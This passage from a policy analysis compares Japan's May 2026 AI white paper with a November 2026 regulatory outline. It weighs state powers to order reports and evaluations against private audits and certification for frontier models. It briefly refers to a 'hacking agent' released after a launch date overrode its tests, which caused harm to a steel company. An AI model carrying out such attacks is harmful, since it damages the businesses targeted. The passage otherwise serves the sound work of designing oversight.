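This does not rule out private assessments. The duty to take safety measures is broad enough for later rules or guidelines to include an outside evaluation. A provider could also send officials an auditor's report to show that it had met the duty. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be less useful, because it would not cover the March version's tests.

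The white paper says more about private or independent checks than the outline does. It argues that politicians should stop debating whether regulation is too strong or too weak and *design trust* from three components: rules, technical controls and users' understanding of AI. It includes model evaluation and audits among the technical controls, and calls for companies to make AI systems auditable from the design stage.

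| Subject | White paper, May 2026 | Outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Consider them for malicious companies that ignore requests under Article 16 | For failing to report or defying an order |
| Reports | Continue to study reports on how providers of AI important to society organise their safety work | After serious harm, and when the state asks |
| Evaluation | Build up Japan AISI as the centre of model evaluation | A larger legal role for Japan AISI, not yet defined |
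| Audits | Develop technical audit schemes with other countries, and discuss when to audit especially powerful models | No task for private auditors |
| Certification | Study it for AI robots, and reform it together with regulation and standards | No task for certifiers |

The reports proposed in the white paper would have been useful in the case of the hacking agent. If the company had been required to describe how it decides whether a version is ready for release, officials might have noticed before March that a launch date could override the tests. Reports made only after an accident would have come too late to help the steel company.

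But the white paper does not propose private certification of frontier models either. It discusses certification mainly for robots, and proposes that the economy ministry convene experts to consider robot safety standards, certification, insurance and accident liability. The subcommittee does not specify whether governments or private firms would carry out the international audits.

### The case for state powers, and for private checks

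The first argument for state powers over the models the outline covers is that some companies don't want to be checked. A certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but that has little effect on a company that never applied for one. The working group has already heard of businesses that did not cooperate with an inquiry under Article 16. IT之家 (2026), relaying Kyodo in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施*, likewise describes the planned orders and penalties as a way to deal with malicious companies that refuse to talk.

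A government can also act during an attack, when an annual audit is no help, and can share secret information about threats more easily with its own evaluators than with a private firm. Its officials don't depend on the company for future work, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who were hired by the factories they audited. Nobody has yet written good certification requirements for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but officials can at least respond to the facts of a particular case.

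However, officials could use most of the proposed powers only after learning that something is wrong. An outside evaluator who tests every major version could find the problem before release. Specialist evaluators may also have more experience with frontier models than a small Japanese institute, and could take on some of its work.

Governments have their own conflicts of interest. The Cabinet Office would supervise providers under a law whose main purpose is to promote AI, and the working group wants to keep that purpose. Officials might hesitate to criticise a Japanese company the government had supported, or a foreign one whose investment it wanted. A private evaluator chosen by the provider has a worse conflict, but one appointed and paid through a common fund might be more independent than either the government or an evaluator the provider chose.

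Buyers also need to learn something from the check. If providers send confidential reports to the state, the car parts maker will learn nothing new about the hacking agent. A published certificate or audit summary would at least show what was checked and what the result was, so the company could compare the agent with other products. The law would probably not regulate the email program, so voluntary certification or testing may be the only outside check available to its customers.

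State powers seem necessary for the small group of providers in the outline, because a voluntary certificate can't compel an unwilling company to answer. But the state doesn't have to collect all the evidence itself. The bill could include a limited version of the audit duty that a panel member suggested in 2024, letting officials order an outside evaluation after a serious incident or when a provider's reports were inconsistent. Officials would choose the evaluator and set the fee, which the provider would pay. Both the state and Japan AISI would receive the full results. For the hacking agent, such an order would come in May at the earliest. To catch the missing tests by March, the law would also have to require an evaluation before each major release.
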